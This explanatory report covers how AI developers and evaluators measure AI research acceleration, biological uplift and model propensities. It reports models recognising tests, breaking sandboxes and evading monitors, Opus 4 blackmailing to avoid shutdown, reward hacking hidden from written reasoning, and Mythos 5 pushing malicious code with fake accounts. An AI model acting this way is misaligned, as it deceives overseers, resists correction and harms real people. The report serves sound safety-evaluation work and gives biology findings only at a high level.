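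Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. In October, Decrypt reported that the company had seen no significant acceleration of its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

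The October statement deserves more weight because it includes measurements, but those measurements don't rule out a large contribution from AI. A person may spend only five minutes steering a change that used to take a day. Anthropic also reasons that if its index shows overall progress has not accelerated, AI can't be accelerating it much, but this holds only if progress would otherwise have continued at the same rate. If new ideas are getting harder to find and the pace would have fallen to 60% of its old level without AI, AI could have made research 1.67 times as fast and the index would still rise at the same rate as before.

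Kavukcuoglu could therefore be right about AI's contribution without contradicting the October figures. To check this, outsiders would need to know how much compute and labour went into each model, as well as its score. In its review, METR asked Anthropic for such figures, including spending on research and the efficiency of its algorithms over time.

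## Biological risk: knowledge tests, fine-tuning and laboratory trials

METR's trials measured how much AI helps experienced developers. In biology, the main worry is that AI could help novices, because many more people might be able to produce a dangerous virus if a model could replace an expert adviser. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

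No ethical experiment can measure biological risk directly, so researchers measure parts of it. Written tests show whether a model knows what an experienced virologist knows. Fine-tuning shows how much more a determined person could get out of a model by modifying it, which matters most when anyone can download the weights. Laboratory trials show what people achieve with a model's help, though the results also depend on what they ask, whether they notice wrong answers and their manual skill.

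### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio. Its 322 questions, some with images, concern practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. The test excludes openly hazardous material. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects all the true statements and no others.

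The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports the test's first results, from 2025. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of them. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists a score of about 54% for the next OpenAI model.

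The strict scoring makes these gaps look larger than they are. On a question with five statements, someone with a 74% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, has a 0.74⁵, or 22%, chance of getting the whole question right. At 85% per statement, that chance is 44%. So o3 could double the virologists' score while making a little over half as many mistakes. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and, unlike in a real laboratory, could not ask colleagues.

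Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers only the 107 questions that need no images, out of a reported total of 279. Refusals also make scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about dangerous pathogens but did very well on the rest. Scoring only the answered questions is fair if the refused ones were no harder, but checking this requires a version of the model that answers them.

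Like Anthropic's automated research tasks, knowledge tests were most useful while models scored poorly on them, because a model that knows less than a virologist is unlikely to replace one as an adviser. A high score doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Ordinary safety tests of such a model mostly measure how often it refuses to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a modified version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

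Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology and on searching the web. (They ran a similar study for hacking.)

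The modified model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four SecureBio tests, including the VCT, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the extra training targeted that skill.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss usually scored highest among the open models, but often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so these comparisons probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. The comparison with o3 may instead understate what gpt-oss can do, because the training sets were small and the scaffolds simple, and a better-prepared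 attacker might get more out of it.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release. They also warn about relying on comparisons with existing open models, because each new release could pass by being only slightly more capable than the last, and a series of them could still reach a dangerous level.

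### METR's review and the missing threshold

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven on eliciting the model's abilities but only two of the six on additional tests. One recommendation led OpenAI to rerun all the models on a fixed version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in protocols, because an earlier version had overstated performance.

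The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the release was wise. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

The most important gap that METR found was in the definition of High. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss fell below o3, which fell below High. But o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasons for them. Metrologists published their conditions for redefining the kilogram years in advance, so outsiders could see which one they dropped, but nobody outside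 OpenAI can check its thresholds in this way.

### Novices at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can use the information that models provide. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer tasks, each either with AI or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

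The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation, with five independent statements per question.

| Who took the VCT | Score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 74% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 77% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 52.0% | 88% |

The novices did little better than guessing without AI, but slightly better than the virologists with it. Across all the tests, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The published figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The VCT result comes from only ten people, and some participants in the study had experience testing language models.

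The novices also got much less from the models than they could have. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may replace good advice with their own guesses.

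AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, in which participants with it scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped mainly by finding and explaining the literature, but they had already given both groups the key published paper. Refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the task.

This trial supports the VCT less than it seems to, because it measured success with the VCT and similar tests. If skill at answering such questions has little to do with laboratory work, both results are misleading in the same way. SecureBio also wrote several of the tests and helped run the trial.

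### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A trial in a real laboratory doesn't share that weakness. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

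The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants practiced measuring liquids, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. GPT-5 became available on August 7, about two weeks before the end. Beforehand, everyone received four hours of training in using AI.

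The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, or no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

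The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks. These leads are not 21 independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task can show up at every step after it. The pattern suggests that AI helped people get started.

### How much the trial could have missed

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can exclude a very large effect but not a moderate one. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group was 24%. If AI doubled the odds of success, about two thirds of those who succeeded should have come from that group, and the chance of exactly four was 10%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now put the probability of a doubling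 at about 29%. The same calculation gives 13% for a tripling and 3% for a fivefold increase, each compared with no effect.

Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both forecasts were too high, and the predicted gain of 15 percentage points is outside the approximate 95% interval for the difference, which runs from about 9 points lower with AI to 6 points higher. But the predicted ratio of 2.25 (27/12) is inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial therefore showed that the work was much harder for novices than the forecasters thought, but was less informative about how much AI multiplies their chances.

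That distinction matters for risk because if a thousand people attempted something like this, doubling a 6% success rate would add about 60 successes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. The 2025 trial is fairly good evidence against an effect that large from the models of the time.

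### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Chance may account for part of the gap between the tests and the laboratory. A lack of hands-on skill, which is hard to teach in a text conversation, may also have held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second week and the eighth. But AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on manual technique.

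The participants' notebooks point to a different problem, in how the original analysis scored the choice of materials for the DNA task, a choice people can work out entirely on a computer. The analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, which found that many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

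By the new count, 33 people used the right materials, 29 of them also used the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 had chosen the right materials and method and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task.

That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The authors also already had a view on the matter, since Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had argued for SecureBio nine days earlier, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection against misuse. Still, bad advice was clearly part of the problem, because the notebooks show what people used, and Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers on this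 task.

It is harder to tell how much of the bad advice was due to the models and how much to the questions. Experts write the VCT questions in technical language and know which details matter. A novice may leave out a detail the model needs to answer correctly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. That comparison is weak, since struggling participants may have asked for more help.

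A future trial could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third group, whose members would get advice from an experienced user who questions the same models on their behalf. If this group did much better than novices using AI on their own, the problem would be the novices' questions. If it did no better, researchers would need to examine the models' knowledge or the participants' practical laboratory skills.

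### Newer models and slower trials

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so they expect a new trial could find a larger effect. The rise in VCT scores from 43.8% to about 54% also suggests a larger effect, but high VCT scores did not predict the result in 2025. The corrected mistakes are better evidence because they come from work the novices had to do.

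Other tests suggest that the improvement is uneven. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported in October that the UK AI Security Institute had found that models were better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgement.

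A new laboratory trial would be the most direct check. METR (2026) published a proposal by one of the 2025 trial's leaders to run such a trial about every six months and use the results to check the faster written tests. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

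The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak. OpenAI can do that for models it runs on its own servers, but not for gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025. The laboratory trial ended that month, and its results came out six months later.

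## How models behave when they may know they are being tested

The laboratory trial measured what novices could do with a model's help. Developers also need to know what a model will do when it works alone, such as whether it will stay within the limits its users set. The rule that the best valid result outweighs the average doesn't apply to this question of propensity. A single forbidden act proves only that the model sometimes acts that way, and developers need to know how often it does so in ordinary work. Testers can't estimate that rate more accurately by pushing the model harder, because the pushing changes the behavior they want to measure.

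Testing a model may change how it behaves. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass every test it recognizes. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by running auditing agents that look for misbehavior.

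| Route | What it observes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scenarios | Conduct in an invented situation | The model may recognize the staging |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes before it acts | The text may omit the real reason or give a false one |
| Self-description | Answers to questions about the model's own traits and choices | The answers may not match its conduct |
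| Probes and steering | Internal activations, and the effect of changing them | The pattern may encode something other than the trait |
| Records of real use | Logs and reported incidents | Cases surface unevenly, and nobody may know how many chances there were |

A model that tries to look well behaved could distort the first three in the same direction. Probes are less vulnerable to this, though in the auditing game they also reacted to harmless quirks of wording.

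### A large improvement in the sandbox

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

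The UK's AISI separately tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The two figures come from different tests, but a rough calculation shows why the second weakens the first. A rate of 3.1% means 31 violations in 1,000 runs. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, all 31 violations could have come from the other 40, which would mean that the model breaks the rules 78% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. The 3.1% rate is also consistent with violations spread evenly across all the runs, in which case suspicion makes no difference.

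A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it may raise the possibility out of habit and then ignore it. Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

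Whether awareness alone could explain the improvement since Mythos 5 depends heavily on which measure of awareness is right. Suppose both models break the rules at the same rate when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. For the overall rate to fall from 39% to 3.1%, the share of unsuspecting runs would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 13. Mythos 5 must have been unsuspecting in at least 39% of its runs, so Mythos 5.2 would have to be unsuspecting in between 3% and 8%. AISI's figure implies that it was unsuspecting in 4%, which is inside that range. Anthropic's implies 57%, which is far above it and would mean that most of the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 also suggests this, since it broke the rules about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 with a lower awareness score.

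This disagreement is older than Mythos 5.2. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and AISI already disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

How often a model mentions that it suspects a test is a poor guide to how often it suspects one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Between the two models, the share of interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness fell from 11% to 2.3%. A tester who read only the transcripts would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling. Stated awareness can also rise, and Anthropic reports that it rose significantly for another model,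 Claude Sonnet 5.

### Suppressing the suspicion

Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the change in Mythos 5.2's behavior when it no longer suspects it is being tested.

One approach is to sort runs by whether the model says it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This difference doesn't prove that believing it was being tested made the model hold back, because a model that has already decided on blackmail might be less inclined to call the situation a test.

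Activation steering lets researchers control when a model suspects it is being tested. They subtract the direction in the activations that separates test-like situations from real ones. If misbehavior then rises, the suspicion was probably suppressing it. They also need to try random changes of the same size, since any disturbance may make a model behave worse.

In 2025 Hua and colleagues tested steering on a model with a known behavior, much as researchers use password-locked models to check elicitation. They trained the model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code during evaluations but not in real use. Steering made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This shows the method can work, at least on a behavior that researchers trained into the model.

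Results are less consistent for ordinary models. Abdelnabi and Salem, also in 2025, steered several open-weight reasoning models towards and away from awareness of tests. This changed the models' compliance with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Testers therefore can't correct a model's score for awareness by a fixed amount. Anthropic ran experiments to suppress test awareness in Mythos Preview. Even a null result from such an experiment would be hard to interpret, because the model might represent this awareness in more than one way, and the researchers might have suppressed only one of them.

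### When Google penalized written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. This works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which the written reasoning came to reflect the model's behavior less closely. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task) had accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning.

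*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a great improvement while the behavior got worse. Suspicious words also declined more than open hacking did. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 silent and 89 openly discussed. If the 26% increase applies to hacks themselves, there were 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about a tenth. The model apparently still discussed most of its hacks but used fewer suspicious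 words.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

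The two measures agreed well enough until training began to optimize for one of them. A second method of measurement is a weaker check once a developer has used it as a training target. This could happen to a staged test if a developer trained a model until it passed, or to a probe if a developer trained a model against its readings.

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any penalty, because a model may not need to write its reasoning down. In spring 2026, METR found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. AISI has since tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.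 Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The 45% measures capability, and a higher refusal rate would not change it. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

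Access to reasoning also mattered in a test with a human attacker. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

### What models say about themselves

Asking a model about its character takes much less effort than any of these methods. In 2023 Serapio-García and colleagues gave language models two standard personality questionnaires and found that the larger, instruction-trained models answered the two consistently. When they told a model to take on a trait, the trait also showed up in social media posts it wrote. But the two questionnaires share a method, so their agreement may reflect the method rather than the model's character, a problem the multitrait-multimethod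 matrix was designed to expose. Writing a post in character is also a weak test of conduct.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) compared models' descriptions of themselves in questionnaires with their behavior in tasks that measured tendencies such as risk-taking and sycophancy. The descriptions were stable but did not reliably predict the behavior. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers in the expected direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behavior.

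Self-description can still be informative. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that never used the word "risk" or described the pattern. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model may therefore be better at reporting a trait that recent training has strongly instilled than the mild, general traits in a personality questionnaire. A developer who asks a model about itself doesn't know in advance which kind of trait the question concerns.

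A real incident in July 2026 allowed a harder comparison. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

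*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

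The model's reasoning, direct answers and actions each support a different conclusion about it. The reasoning alone suggests an honest mistake about what was real. The direct answers make that harder to believe, because the model could reach the right conclusion when asked. It may still not have considered the question while doing the task, which would be carelessness rather than malice. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that reasons its way to the conclusion that its victims aren't real could do the same outside a test.

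The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model may behave better in an alignment test if it suspects it is being tested. The incident suggests that a model may also behave worse in a hacking exercise if it believes everything is simulated, because attacking is the point of the exercise. The 39% for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's weakened sandbox could therefore be too high as an estimate of its behavior in real work, and the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 could be too low, but nobody knows which way either figure is biased.

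### Incidents and their missing denominator

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside four large companies would attempt harmful actions. The assessment relied largely on 44 incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and on deceptiveness, which is what the agent did to avoid detection. METR also considered what the companies' training rewarded and which kinds of evidence were conspicuously absent. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and synthetic demonstrations of misbehavior.

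That ranking is reasonable because a propensity benchmark is a collection of staged scenarios, so it has all the problems of the sandbox results. Its designers also have to guess which situations will lead a model to misbehave. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them, and a short artificial dilemma may never create that pressure. An incident also shows directly that the behavior can happen, whatever the model believed at the time.

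The record of Mythos 5 supports METR's choice. Before its release, Anthropic found that the model behaved slightly worse in alignment tests than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8, and better than every other earlier Claude model. A few weeks later, it attacked a real software project. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

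But a list of incidents isn't enough to calculate a rate, which also requires the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on that number. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and found the same four and no others as serious.

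Three cases in 141,000 is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because such an incident was unlikely or impossible in most of the added transcripts. In AISI's exercise, the rate was 21% (9 of 43 runs, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), although this counts a wider range of actions. None of these is the rate at which Claude breaks into other people's systems in general. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model could reach a real system and had something to gain from doing so. Counting those runs requires someone to read the transcripts where nothing went wrong.

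The scan may also have missed cases. Its first stage searched for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from hacking evaluations built by one partner, in which a misconfiguration gave the model internet access even though its instructions said it was offline. A different kind of incident might be harder to spot, particularly for a reviewer from the same family of models.

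A collection of incidents can make models look worse than they are, because dramatic cases are more likely to reach the public than dull ones. It can also make them look better, because successful concealment leaves no incident to report, and this effect grows as models become more skilled. METR says it knows of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is much less reassuring about careful attempts than about clumsy ones, because careful attempts are harder to detect. Companies also decide what to report, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them, so readers can't tell from the 44 cases which developer's models misbehave most.

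Testers who run the tasks themselves know the total number of runs, so they can calculate how often models cheat. METR found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. AISI also treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. These figures come from tests of ability, which offer fewer signs that anyone is judging the model's honesty.

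Researchers can also measure how often a model misbehaves by starting from real work. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview tested for destructive actions by resampling transcripts from Claude Code. In such a test, researchers cut off the record of a real session before a decision and let the new model continue from there many times. A real user created the setting, and the researchers know how many chances the model had. They still have to simulate the computer's responses after the cut, and an inconsistent response can reveal the test.
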